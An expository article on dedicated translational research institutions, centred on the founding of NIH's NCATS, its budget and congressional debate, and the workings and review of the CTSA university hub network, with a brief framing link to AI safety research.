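# Dedicated translational research institutions, from NCATS and the CTSA program to AI safety

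## What translational institutions are for

A translational research institution is an organisation whose main task is to turn research findings into things people use, such as a drug, a surgical procedure or an engineering practice. Universities and companies also do much of this work, alongside teaching, discovery or sales. The best-known American example is the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), one of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. Its main program, the Clinical and Translational Science Awards (CTSA), supports a network of more than 60 biomedical research institutions, according to NCATS's budget request to Congress, *Congressional Justification FY 2027*. Britain, Germany and the European Union have set up their own translational institutions, some for medicine and some for manufacturing.

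Austin (2018), then director of NCATS, defined translation in *Translating Translation* as the process of turning an observation made in a laboratory, clinic or community into an intervention that improves health. The definition is deliberately broad, and includes pills, devices, operations and ways of helping people stop smoking. Translation also doesn't have to start in a laboratory. Austin notes that until fairly recently, most successful translation began with an observation in a clinic or in public health, and the basic discoveries came afterwards.

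### One drug from T0 to T4

Researchers commonly divide medical translation into five stages. *A framework for clinical and translational research in the era of rigor* summarizes them: T0 is basic research, T1 carries basic research into humans, T2 carries findings to patients, T3 carries them into general practice, and T4 carries them to whole populations or communities. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, went through all five stages, and *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes* (Holst, 2026) gives the dates.

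In 1983 researchers cloned a hamster gene and found that it contained two sequences resembling the hormone glucagon. By 1987 they knew that one of these, GLP-1, comes from the gut and prompts the pancreas to release insulin, in people as well as animals. All of this work, including the human experiments, counts as T0 because its purpose was to understand the body, not yet to treat anyone.

T1 began in earnest in 1993, when researchers infused GLP-1 into people with long-standing, severe type 2 diabetes and brought their blood sugar down to normal within four hours. But half of any dose disappears from the blood in about two minutes, and larger injections to compensate caused nausea and vomiting. So researchers went back to the laboratory. In 1995 they identified the enzyme that destroys the hormone, and several companies developed drugs to block it. Another approach used a molecule that acts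 on the same receptor as GLP-1 and is found in the saliva of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. A synthetic version, exenatide, was approved in 2005. Chemists at the Danish company Novo Nordisk attached a fatty acid to GLP-1 so that it binds to albumin, a protein in the blood, and stays in circulation longer. *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide* (Knudsen and Lau, 2019) describes from inside the company the search for a fatty acid and a chemical linker that would bind to albumin without weakening the drug's effect on its receptor. That search produced liraglutide, approved in 2009, and then semaglutide, which patients inject once a week.

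T2 covers trials in patients, which led to semaglutide's approval for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. T3 covers questions that arise in ordinary medical practice, such as how slowly to raise the dose so that patients can tolerate it and what to do when they stop taking the drug. T4 concerns whole populations, and the World Health Organization now lists GLP-1 drugs as essential medicines. Thirty-four years passed between the hamster gene and semaglutide's first approval, and during that time the research went back from patients to the laboratory. Austin dislikes the phrase "drug development pipeline" for this reason.

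The stage labels are hard to apply consistently. For *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* (Surkis, Hogle and colleagues, 2016), staff from five CTSA institutions agreed on definitions of T0 to T4 and then sorted the same published papers. In three pilot rounds, they agreed unanimously on between 0 and 14% of the papers. Unanimity among seven or more sets of codes is a demanding standard, but even when the team ignored a single dissenter, agreement never rose above 25%. Agreement improved only once the coders had a detailed checklist. Official models also differ. NCATS places basic research before translation starts, whereas a 2013 Institute of Medicine report counted T0 as part of translation and put animal studies in it. An institution that promises to move research from T1 to T2 therefore needs to set its classification rules first, so that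 others can check whether it has kept the promise.

### Why useful findings stall

Semaglutide had a large market and a company that already sold diabetes drugs, but many findings have neither. Collins (2011), then director of the NIH, made the case for NCATS in *Reengineering Translational Science*. He counted therapies for only about 200 of roughly 4,000 conditions with a known molecular cause. By his figures, a new drug took about 13 years from the discovery of its target to approval, more than 95% of attempts failed, and each success cost over $1 billion, including the cost of failures. Collins chose these numbers to support his argument for a new institution. He said drug candidates were failing between discovery, which public funding had made strong, and late clinical trials, which companies ran well. In this gap, commonly called the "valley of death", a project has outgrown research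 grants but is still too uncertain for investors.

Sometimes nobody pays for the next step in developing a treatment. A research grant typically ends with a publication, but the work a regulator wants next, such as toxicology and a reliable manufacturing process, yields little that a journal would publish. Companies also leave treatments unfinished. One biotechnology company dropped a gene therapy for methylmalonic acidemia, a rare and life-threatening disease in which the body cannot break down fats and proteins properly. According to NCATS, the company's reasons had nothing to do with the therapy's promise. The company donated the therapy to the NIH, and NCATS and several other institutes are now finishing its development.

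In other cases someone could pay for the next stage, but the odds of success are too low. Suppose the stage costs $20 million and one project in twenty eventually succeeds. A firm then needs a success to be worth $400 million just to recover its spending on that stage, before counting later trials or the years of waiting. A project worth less than that to the firm can still be worth doing, because some of the health benefit goes to people the firm cannot charge. Public bodies try to persuade others to take on such projects by paying for the early, uncertain steps, which people in the field call de-risking.

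Different people may also have the necessary skills. A biochemist who finds a drug target seldom knows how to run a clinical trial and may never read work by people who do. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) examined citations between journals. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, then the most cited journal in science, received 404,397 citations in 2005, of which nine came from *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* did not cite the leading journal on clinical research methods that year.

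Markets do worst where the benefit is spread over many parties. A better laboratory test for toxicity would help every drug company, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Collins calls such problems precompetitive. His examples include the shortage of trained people and the need for methods to check whether a drug target is worth pursuing.

A founder needs to know what is holding findings back before choosing an institution's design, because the remedy depends on the cause. A grant helps a project that no one else will pay for, but it does little for a laboratory that has no toxicologist. Hiring toxicologists, in turn, will not make rival firms share the cost of a common test.

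### Two measurements of the gap

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis examined how often promising basic research leads to clinical use. They searched six leading basic-science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They found 101 and traced each to October 2002. By then, 27 had led to a published randomized trial, and 19 of those had led to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a technology licensed for clinical use, and one of the five was in wide use. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later. When an author of the original paper worked for a company, the move into human testing was about eight times as fast, though the confidence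 interval ran from three to nineteen.

Companies may join the projects that already look best, so the eightfold figure does not show that their involvement causes progress. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), a commentary on the study, Ioannidis reads the figure as a sign that firms mostly develop research they joined at the start and seldom pick up what others have discovered on public grants. If so, a public body could develop the discoveries that firms pass over. But he also raises the possibility that the basic science was often immature and its claims premature. Work based on a false finding should stall, and he later gave an example of a celebrated finding that failed to replicate. In 1994 *Nature* put on its cover a gene whose variants supposedly explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density, but a study about a hundred times larger eventually found no association.

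The cut-off date also affects the count. If the 1983 paper on the GLP-1 gene had been among the 101, it would have counted as unlicensed in October 2002, three years before exenatide reached the market.

A newer count starts at a later stage, with therapies already tested in animals. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, drew 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews of animal-to-human translation. Among therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% reached some human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% approval. The approval rate matches the older study's five in 101, but most of the basic-science promises in that study never reached a randomized trial, while most of the animal-tested therapies that did reach one never won approval. Approval rates also differed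 widely by field, with 1% of 166 circulatory therapies approved, compared with 20% of 15 cancer therapies. As *The 5% Problem* (2026) points out, therapies can miss approval for lack of money, a market or a workable manufacturing process, so the approval rate is not a clean measure of how well animal experiments predict results in people.

The other familiar number is 17 years, the time that research supposedly takes to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that put a figure on some delay in health research, and found three that had arrived at 17 by different roads:

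- Balas and Boren measured from original research to use in practice, but they did it by adding up separate studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for it stretches the total to anywhere between 17 and 23.
- Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of citations. Three took 17 years, one took 13 and one took 21.
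- Wratschko, in a book on the drug industry, gave 17 years as the upper limit for the path from discovery to market.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement is partly an artefact, because citation indexes and people's memories cover a limited period, which caps any estimate. Only one study in their review followed research all the way into practice. The choice of endpoints also matters a great deal, as GLP-1 shows. Semaglutide was approved 34 years after the gene was discovered, but exenatide was approved only 12 years after the 1993 infusions. *So what?* (2025) reports a more recent estimate, an average of 15 years from publication to implementation for five cancer-control practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination.

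Delay lowers the return on research. Morris and colleagues cite a study of British cardiovascular research in which the health gains alone returned 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, and 13% if the lag fell to 10. But some delay is protective because it leaves time to find out whether a treatment works. Doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective. Halving the 17-year lag is therefore a poor target. A new institution would do better to pick one step in one field, measure how long that step takes, and ask how much of the delay is protective.

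### Translational research and translational science

Austin distinguishes translational research from translational science. Translational research tries to move a particular finding, for a particular target or disease, one step closer to use. Translational science studies the steps themselves and looks for causes of failure that many projects share, such as wrong toxicity predictions, data systems that cannot exchange records, and trials that cannot recruit enough patients. The gene therapy for methylmalonic acidemia is translational research. NCATS's long-running support for tissue chips, devices that mimic human organs for testing drug candidates, is translational science, because a better test is useful whatever the disease.

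NCATS claims translational science as its purpose, with good reason. Austin acknowledges that virtually every NIH institute and every drug company already does translational research, so a centre that did only that would have trouble justifying its existence. The definition of translational science has since shifted a little. Austin wrote of understanding the principles that underlie each step of translation. *About Translational Science*, from NCATS, defines the field as generating innovations to overcome longstanding obstacles, including financial and administrative ones. This aim is more practical but also looser, since it can now include work such as designing a faster contract form.

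General methods are also hard to separate from particular projects in daily work, because they have to be tested on particular projects. One drug project can serve both purposes if the team gets something from it that others can reuse. Otherwise, an evaluator should credit the project only with the drug.

### The forms such a body can take

Translational bodies differ mainly in who does the work and where they do it. Five forms recur:

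- A network of university hubs pays academic medical institutions to provide services, training and pilot funding to their own researchers, as the CTSA program does.
- A public development team takes on stalled candidates and does the laboratory and regulatory work itself.
- A centre inside a hospital or another user organisation puts researchers beside the people who will apply their results.
- A contract research institute, such as those of Germany's Fraunhofer society, solves technical problems for industry and earns part of its income that way.
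- A shared facility opens costly equipment and expertise to many outside users.

Before choosing a form, a founder has to decide whether a new institution is needed at all, or whether existing organisations could do the job with more money or different rules. The founder then has to settle on the form, who will fund it, and who will pick the projects. The founder also needs a way to tell whether the institution makes a difference, which means estimating what would have happened without it, and some idea of how such institutions usually go wrong. In AI safety research, which develops methods for making AI models safer and for testing how safe they are, a founder also has to ask who already carries those methods to the companies that train the most capable models, and whether a dedicated institution would get more of them into regular use.

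## Deciding whether a new body is needed: the founding of NCATS

NCATS was founded on 23 December 2011, nineteen months after Francis Collins asked an advisory board how the NIH should organise its translational work. Supporters and opponents argued in reports, meetings and congressional testimony, most of which is public. Much of the argument was about whether existing bodies could do the job and what a new one would displace.

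### Collins's charge and the board's diagnosis

Congress created the Scientific Management Review Board in 2006 to advise the NIH director on reorganisations. Norman Augustine, the retired head of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and its members included directors of NIH institutes, university leaders and an executive of the drug company Eli Lilly. On 19 May 2010 Collins asked the board to identify what an effective translational medicine program would have to do, and to survey the NIH's existing programs and recommend how to organise them. Both tasks presupposed that the NIH should have such a program.

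A working group of the NIH Scientific Management Review Board held five meetings and a two-day public forum, where it heard from patient groups, investors, companies and universities. The board's *Report on Translational Medicine and Therapeutics* (2010) states that 95% of candidate drugs prove ineffective. It adds that companies had less to spend on research and would lose more revenue as patents expired and health systems held down costs. But it also notes that genomics and molecular biology had produced more potential drug targets than ever, and that academic researchers had gained tools, such as robotic screening of chemical libraries, that let them take part in drug development. Congress had also just authorised the Cures Acceleration Network, a grant program for treatments that the market was unlikely to develop, and the program needed an organisation to run it.

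Drugs fail because the target was wrong, the compound is toxic or the trial was poor. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a founder has to know why drugs fail before deciding what to fix. In testimony to Congress, NCATS's first acting director, Thomas Insel, put the failure rate at about 90% of compounds that enter clinical testing. He attributed roughly a third of failures to toxicity that animal and laboratory studies had not predicted, which is a problem a research program can work on (Insel, 2012, *Fiscal Year 2013 Budget Request*).

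The board proposed six functions for a new centre:

- supporting translational research
- giving researchers one place to find tools and expertise
- bringing partners together across sectors
- expanding precompetitive work, for instance by rewarding people who publish their failures
- training investigators
- improving communication among everyone involved

The centre was to focus mainly on helping other people's projects. It could run some of its own drug projects, but only to advance the science of drug development.

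The board wanted the NIH to judge the centre in the long run by its contribution to new products and how fast they arrived. Since that would take many years, it also asked for interim measures, perhaps at two, five and ten years. These included more collaborations between sectors, more investigators doing translational research, new technologies, new leads for basic science, a portfolio that did not duplicate other institutes' work, and a web portal that people used. The board did not say what result would count as failure, and most of its interim measures track activity. The number of partnerships and investigators could grow while drugs kept failing at the same rate.

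### The options and the vote

The working group quickly rejected the two extremes, which were to change nothing and to merge every translational program at the NIH. It then compared versions of a middle course. In one, a new centre would absorb six existing operations:

- the Molecular Libraries Program, which screens chemicals for useful biological effects
- Therapeutics for Rare and Neglected Diseases (TRND), which prepares drugs for their first human trials
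- Rapid Access to Interventional Development (RAID), which gives researchers access to contract manufacturing and toxicology
- a regulatory science initiative with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
- the CTSA program
- the NIH Clinical Center, the agency's research hospital

Other versions left the CTSA program or the Clinical Center outside the new centre but formally linked to it. The group looked for programs that served many diseases and were directly relevant to developing treatments. It included the CTSA program but left out the Clinical Center, because that hospital was already closely tied to the other institutes' in-house research.

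The CTSA program belonged to the National Center for Research Resources (NCRR), which also paid for shared instruments, primate centres and research capacity in poorly funded states. CTSA made up about 39% of NCRR's budget. On the day of the vote, NCRR's director, Barbara Alving, suggested an alternative to the board. An expert panel would review three small programs, Molecular Libraries, TRND and RAID, and the NIH would then consider moving them into NCRR under a new director. Her slides, which the NIH published together with Gallin's *The NIH Clinical Center and the Proposed New Center* (2010), compared the three programs' combined budget of $143 million with NCRR's $1.2 billion. The working group's two main options had not included enlarging NCRR.

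The board voted 12 to 1 for a new centre that same day, 7 December 2010, before NIH had fully studied how the centre would affect NCRR and other programs. The motion also endorsed a fuller study of those effects, due in about three months.

### The end of the National Center for Research Resources

By the time the board next met, by telephone on 23 February 2011, Collins had sent the proposal to the health secretary and hoped to open NCATS by October. An NIH task force had recommended distributing NCRR's programs among other parts of the agency. According to the minutes of the NIH Scientific Management Review Board (2011), board member Thomas Kelly of the Sloan-Kettering Institute objected that the board had never seriously discussed ending NCRR. He asked whether the board should now study it in depth, and whether the task force had considered moving only CTSA and leaving the rest of NCRR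 intact.

Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director and co-chair of the task force, answered that the task force had considered keeping NCRR but concluded that its remaining programs would gain more from being placed alongside related institutes. Augustine pointed out that the board had met five times on the translational plan, and acknowledged that the budget cycle had influenced its timing. But those meetings had been about creating NCATS, not the abolition of NCRR that Kelly was asking about.

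NCRR's users had practical worries. A representative of vision researchers told the board that 55% of the American members who answered a survey received direct or indirect support from NCRR programs. She feared that shared instruments would lose their funding and that states with few other facilities would suffer. Tabak had told the board earlier in the meeting that the NIH did not intend to eliminate any program. After scientists argued for keeping the division that supports animal research whole, the task force had also changed its mind about splitting it up.

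The conference report on the 2012 spending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Military Construction and Veterans Affairs and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2012* (2011), gives the final division of NCRR's $1.26 billion. About $523 million went to NCATS and $340 million to the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. The NIH director's office received $305 million, including funding for the primate centres and shared instruments, and smaller sums went to other institutes. Congress also raised funding for the program serving poorly funded states from $226 million to $276 million. But by March 2012 the chairman of the House subcommittee that funds the NIH was objecting to proposed cuts to that program, according to the Alliance for Eye and Vision Research's *Legislative Updates*.

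NCATS took NCRR's place in the statute. Congress replaced "research resources" with "advancing translational sciences" in the heading of that part and rewrote the purpose below it. Alving's plan would also have put CTSA and the drug development programs in a single centre, but the other $735 million of programs would have stayed where they were.

### Congress and the first budget

The administration's budget for fiscal year 2012 described NCATS only vaguely and did not formally request its funding. Collins announced a search for a director anyway. On 15 June 2011 the subcommittee's chairman, Montana Republican Denny Rehberg, wrote to the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, that he was "very troubled" and that the subcommittee could not responsibly act without a proper budget amendment. She replied on 6 July with 79 pages of detail. Scientific American's *Congressional Paralysis Puts NIH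 Drug-Development Center in Limbo*, a reprinted *Nature* report from that September, suggests that Rehberg was only part of the problem, since Congress was deadlocked over the whole budget. Collins missed his target of 1 October, and President Obama signed the law creating NCATS on 23 December.

U.S. House and Senate negotiators welcomed NCATS in their conference report but criticised how the administration had requested it. They said the request lacked details, which had caused needless uncertainty and made the proposal look rushed. They had also heard concerns that the NIH had not given the review board the role that the 2006 law required. They told the NIH to take more care with its next planned reorganisation, a merger of its addiction institutes.

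Collins had asked for $721.6 million and received $576.5 million, according to *NIH Translational Science Center Becomes A (Cash-limited) Reality*, a report in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication. Congress cut the Cures Acceleration Network from $100 million to $10 million, which accounted for $90 million of the $145 million shortfall. The conference report also shows how much the NIH was already spending on the programs NCATS inherited.

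| First NCATS budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Requested for fiscal year 2012 | 721.6 |
| Appropriated | 576.5 |
| Already in the 2011 budgets of the inherited programs | 563.4 |
| – CTSA | 457.7 |
| – Other NCRR programs and administration | 63.9 |
| – TRND | 24.0 |
| – Office of Rare Diseases Research | 17.8 |
| Increase over 2011 | 13.1 |

The Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network's *National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS) Established* (2012) gives the usual, higher figure for CTSA's share of the new centre's budget, which is $487.8 million, or 85%. The law, as reproduced on NCATS's *Budget* page, required only that the NIH give CTSA at least $487.8 million from all its accounts together. On either figure, more than four-fifths of NCATS's founding budget went to a program that had been running since 2006. Congress also told the new director not to divert CTSA's resources,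 so whoever took the job would control little of the budget.

### What was new apart from the organisation

About $13 million was new, and up to $10 million of that was for the Cures Acceleration Network. The network brought new powers, including the ability to require matching funds and to use contracts more flexible than ordinary grants. NCATS also had a new mandate to study translation itself. When NIH (2011) announced the centre, it gave as its prime example a project with the FDA and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to develop tissue chips.

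It is less clear that such work needed a new centre. The NIH and DARPA had each committed about $70 million to the chips over five years, and some of the NIH's money came from a fund shared across the agency. The first applications arrived in January 2012, weeks after NCATS opened, so the planning had begun before the centre existed. Insel also told Congress that NCATS had identified an arthritis drug as a possible leukaemia treatment and moved it into a trial within nine months. NCATS was less than three months old when he said this, so the programs it inherited must have done most of that work while they still belonged to other parts of the NIH.

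A better argument for the centre was that it could simplify dealings with companies. Many NIH institutes wanted access to drugs that companies had shelved, and Insel said that NCATS would negotiate one arrangement for all of them instead of leaving the NIH with 26 different ones. Most institutes also focus on particular diseases or organs, so each has only a weak reason to pay for a toxicity test that would help every field. A centre without a disease focus is well suited to take on such a test, though NCRR had no disease focus either.

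### Should the NIH help develop drugs?

The best-known critic of NCATS was Roy Vagelos, the chairman of the biotechnology company Regeneron, who had earlier run Merck's research and then the whole company. He testified to Rehberg's subcommittee on 20 March 2012 as an adviser to a society of biochemists. His *Statement of P. Roy Vagelos, M.D* (2012) used statins to argue that the existing division of labour worked. Academic scientists, funded overwhelmingly by the NIH, had worked out the roughly 20 steps by which the body makes cholesterol and found the one that controls the rate. Companies then competed to develop drugs that blocked that step. The Japanese firm Sankyo found the first inhibitor, and Merck followed with lovastatin, approved in 1987. In a large Scandinavian trial, Merck's next statin, simvastatin, cut deaths from heart attacks by 43%. Vagelos said most of the important drugs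 and vaccines of the previous 30 years had a similar history, and urged Congress to put its money into basic research and young scientists.

Competition also made one delay worse. Sankyo suddenly stopped its human studies and would not explain why. Rumours spread that its drug caused tumours in animals, so Merck suspended its own human studies for two years while it tested lovastatin in animals. Shared safety data or a better toxicity test could have shortened that wait, and NCATS was supposed to work on both.

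In writing, Vagelos was less critical of NCATS than his reputation as its opponent suggests. He thought the spending "might be incrementally helpful". He thought that finding and validating biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect, would help, that toxicology on a chip "would also be interesting and might help", and that training more clinical researchers was a good idea. But he called the search for uses for unapproved drugs "a fishing expedition that has a very low probability of success". He also thought the NIH should not fund clinical studies of new uses for drugs already on sale, because the company that owned the drug would profit and should pay.

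He was blunter in person. Roll Call's *Health Care* (2012) reports him saying that he "probably would not have started NCATS", which he thought lacked the expertise and money to make much difference. He said that anyone who expected NCATS to do something that industry considered critical but was not already doing must "believe in fairies".

Vagelos was right about the money. After CTSA received its guaranteed minimum, NCATS had less than $90 million a year for everything else. At the same hearing Scott Koenig, head of the company MacroGenics, put the average cost of a new drug at $800 million to over $1 billion in his *Hearing Testimony*, misdated 2011. The NIH replied that NCATS would run a few projects as experiments on the process and make tools for others to use, rather than build a drug pipeline. Patient groups answered that for some diseases there was no industry effort to duplicate.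 Amy Comstock Rick of the Parkinson's Action Network had told the review board in 2011 that even opponents of NCATS did not dispute the lack of private money for some kinds of therapy.

Vagelos and Insel disagreed about the facts of drug rescue, the search for uses for shelved compounds. Vagelos called it a fishing expedition. At the same hearing, Insel said that drug rescue and finding new uses for approved drugs were together probably the fastest and most cost-effective route to new therapies. Neither man gave a success rate.

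Koenig spoke for the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented more than 1,100 companies, universities and other bodies. He supported NCATS on the condition that it work on tools and methods useful to the whole industry and set its priorities with advice from drug developers. He also said it should not build its own manufacturing capacity and should keep mainly to laboratory work and the earliest human trials, with more latitude for rare diseases. Koenig thought everyone should endorse the work on predicting toxicity. He warned that new tools would achieve nothing unless companies adopted them and the FDA accepted those that affected approvals.

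Vagelos and Koenig disagreed about whether NCATS should exist, but both saw promise in biomarkers and better toxicity tests. A founder looking for a first project could have started with those.

Others worried about who would pay for NCATS. Anderson (2012), who ran the pro-NCATS group FasterCures, reports Collins's answer at the hearing that basic research would stay at about 54% of the NIH budget and that 98% of NCATS's money came from existing programs. The conference table supports the second figure, so the centre cost basic research very little in its founding year. Critics had a stronger case against the 2013 request, in which the administration asked for a flat NIH budget of $30.9 billion and an extra $64 million for NCATS. That increase would have had to come from elsewhere in the agency, though not necessarily from basic research. Keeping basic research's share constant also offered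 limited reassurance because, as Koenig pointed out, inflation had left the NIH's budget nearly 20% below its 2003 value.

### The conditions Congress attached

Congress addressed the fear of competition by writing limits into the law. The original text in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* required NCATS to form partnerships in ways that avoided duplicating or competing with industry. It also let the centre support clinical trials only through phase IIA, which consists of small early tests of whether a drug works in patients. For a rare disease, NCATS could support trials through phase IIB after 120 days' public notice, if no other organisation produced a credible written plan to continue the work. The government could not take on liability beyond the value of the award.

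Some members of the House wanted to go further, and a draft bill for 2013 would have withheld the Cures Acceleration Network's money until the NIH proposed a formal rule against duplicating or competing with industry. But industry's resistance faded. The Pink Sheet Daily's *NIH Translational Science Center Gets Expanded Powers In Cures Bill* (2015) reported, as Congress debated a new medical research bill, that companies once wary of letting NCATS into phase III trials, the large and expensive final stage, now embraced the idea. Congress raised both limits a step in 2016, and the current U.S. Code allows phase IIB in general and phase III for rare diseases. This suggests that the original fear was overdone, but it does not prove that NCATS had been useful, because a public body that pays for a company's trial subsidizes that company even if it might also compete with it.

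The negotiators of the 2011 law also urged the NIH to report every year on how many TRND projects had started, what each had cost and how each had ended. They wanted the Institute of Medicine to review CTSA within 18 months, and the law required NCATS to publish an annual list of its molecules, trials, tools and partnerships. The TRND report came closer to a test of performance than most of the review board's interim measures, because it covered both the cost and the outcome of each project. But Congress did not specify what results would cause the program to lose its funding.

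### Tests for a founder

Before asking for an institution, a founder should be able to name the obstacle it would remove. The statement "most drugs fail" is too broad, but "a third of failures come from toxicity that existing tests miss" suggests what staff to hire and which companies to consult. The board's report described the problem in broad terms, and Insel described it specifically only after NCATS had opened.

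The founder then has to show that no existing body could remove the obstacle if it had the money and the mandate. The NIH did not show this convincingly in public. NCRR was a plausible candidate, and its director had put a plan in writing, but the board voted without a study comparing it with a new center. There may have been good reasons to start again, such as a need for new leadership or for staff with more experience of drug development. A founder who has such reasons should state them, and should first ask the existing body what it would need to do the job. The study of what a new institution would displace should also come before the vote, when it can still change the decision.

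The founders of a new body should also state from the start what would count as failure. Koenig proposed judging NCATS by whether it significantly reduced the time and expense of developing drugs while opening up new targets. Those are the right kind of outcomes, but they are slow to appear and hard to credit to one small centre. Individual projects can be tested more precisely. The founder of a tissue chip program could commit to ending it if, after seven years, the chips predicted known human toxicities no better than animal studies did, or if no company was using them to decide which drugs to drop.

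## Running a network of university hubs: the CTSA program

The CTSA program receives about two-thirds of NCATS's budget, down from more than four-fifths when the centre opened. Most of the money goes to the hubs, which use it to help researchers carry out studies in people. A hub seldom owns the projects it helps. It keeps specialists on staff whom many studies need for a few weeks but could not afford to employ on their own.

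### What a hub award pays for

A university or medical school applies for a hub award, usually with partner hospitals and other institutions nearby. Awards typically last five to seven years. Hubs employ biostatisticians, research coordinators, regulatory specialists and data managers, according to Clinical Research Forum, an advocacy group. They also give researchers small pilot grants, train junior scientists and involve local communities in planning studies.

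The money comes through several types of grant, each with an NIH code. NCATS's *42nd Meeting of the Advisory Council* (2026), the minutes of a May meeting, describes seven.

| Grant | What it pays for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UM1 | The hub's services, staff, community work and some research of its own | The core award |
| K12 | Salary and protected research time for late-stage postdoctoral fellows and junior faculty | Every hub must have one |
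| T32 | Stipends, tuition and research costs for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows | Separate applications for the two groups |
| R25 | Short research placements and courses, open to undergraduates and more senior trainees | Optional; seven now active |
| RC2 | A risky project on one unmet need, such as telehealth tools for rural patients | Optional |
| U01 | A joint project to build or spread a new tool or method | At least three institutions |
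| U24 | The Trial Innovation Network, which helps researchers run trials at many sites | Serves the whole network |

Little of this work produces new drugs directly. NCATS counts 12 Investigational New Drug applications that the program contributed to between 2021 and 2024, or one for every five hubs. The FDA must clear such an application before a new drug is first tested in people. But many hub projects concern drugs already on sale, devices, or ways of delivering care, and most of those never need one. For example, one group of CTSA researchers wrote an open-source algorithm that lets a smartwatch estimate more accurately how many calories people with obesity burn when they move.

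### One project's path through a hub

Suppose a kidney specialist at a hub's hospital thinks that a cheap drug already on sale could prevent a complication that affects 30% of transplant patients. A hub statistician asks her how large an improvement would change what doctors do, and they settle on a fall from 30% to 20%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of patients needed in each group:

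n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The trial needs 580 patients across its two groups. Her hospital sees 60 eligible patients a year, so if half agree to take part, enrolment will take about 19 years.

So she needs other hospitals, and no funder will pay for a ten-hospital trial based only on an idea. The hub gives her a pilot grant of, say, $50,000 to enrol 20 patients. A regulatory specialist works out whether the FDA has to clear the study, a coordinator recruits the patients, and a data manager builds the database. The hub also invites a group of transplant patients to criticise the plan in what the network calls a Community Engagement Studio. They object to weekly hospital visits, so she replaces half of them with phone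 calls.

From the pilot she learns how many people agree to join, how many drop out and whether the measurements are usable, though twenty patients are far too few to show whether the drug works. She puts these results into an application to the NIH institute that covers kidney disease, which pays for the full trial. The Trial Innovation Network advises her on design and recruitment at no charge, and one ethics board reviews the study for all ten hospitals. At 30 patients per hospital per year, the trial enrolls all its patients in about two years.

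The published results will list the kidney institute as the main funder, although the trial might never have started without the hub. It might also have started anyway, with a statistician borrowed from another department. Evaluators of the program face this uncertainty for thousands of projects.

### From research wards to hubs

Before 2006 the NIH supported clinical research at universities largely through General Clinical Research Centers, a program dating from about 1960. Each centre was a hospital unit with its own beds, nurses and laboratory, where researchers could observe patients closely. The centres suited experiments that required an overnight stay, for example to measure a hormone every hour, but were less useful for large outpatient trials or studies of medical records. Researchers who needed a statistician or advice about the FDA had to look elsewhere in the university. The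 NIH funded the training of clinical researchers through separate grants.

Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH director, wanted each university to gather these functions into one academic home for clinical and translational research. The NIH made the first 12 CTSA awards in 2006 and planned to have about 60 hubs by 2012, while phasing out the older centres. Universities had considerable freedom in organising their hubs. Committees drawn from the hubs ran most of the joint work.

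The new design dealt with fragmentation within each university but did much less about fragmentation between universities, because each of the sixty hubs could build its own contracts, databases and training courses in ways that made sense locally. A trial at ten hubs still needed approval from ten ethics boards.

### The 2013 review

In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, published the review of the program that Congress had requested. Its committee thought the program was contributing to clinical research and should continue, with changes. It made seven recommendations:

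- NCATS should lead the program more actively.
- The consortium should have a simpler structure, with fewer committees.
- Individual hubs should build on their own strengths.
- NCATS should standardise how it evaluates hubs and the program as a whole.
- Training should become more innovative and flexible.
- Communities should take part in every phase of research.
- The program should do more for research on children's health.

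The committee asked for stronger central direction and more variety among the hubs. These aims are compatible if NCATS directs the joint work and lets each hub decide the rest, but someone then has to decide which activities are joint. After the review, NCATS took a larger part in steering the consortium and developed common metrics for the hubs.

Progress on the last recommendation was slower. Nearly all hubs do research on children and have close ties to children's hospitals, but in May 2026 NCATS was still reporting to its council on the creation of a working group on paediatric trials. A network can easily accept a general recommendation to do more in some field, but no single hub then has a specific task.

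### National centres for trials and recruitment

Multi-site trials were the clearest example of a problem that no hub could solve alone. Each new trial needed its own ethics approvals, contracts, recruitment plan and data system, and the team dispersed when the trial ended. In 2016 NCATS funded three Trial Innovation Centers, one at Duke and Vanderbilt, one at Johns Hopkins and Tufts, and one at the University of Utah. It also funded a Recruitment Innovation Center at Vanderbilt, because trials often fail for lack of patients. These centers and the hubs form the Trial Innovation Network.

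Investigators who bring a proposal to the network get free consultations with trial experts. The network also offers tools that any trial can use, including ResearchMatch, which helps researchers find willing participants, and functions for randomly assigning patients to treatments in REDCap, a database program common in universities.

Some of the original problem remains. At the May 2026 meeting, council member Robin Mermelstein called contracting between sites a persistent challenge, even though the network already offers predefined agreements. Jonathan Himmelfarb, another member, pointed out that sites in the same trial perform very differently. A standard contract saves time only if each university's lawyers accept it, and NCATS cannot make a slow hospital recruit faster.

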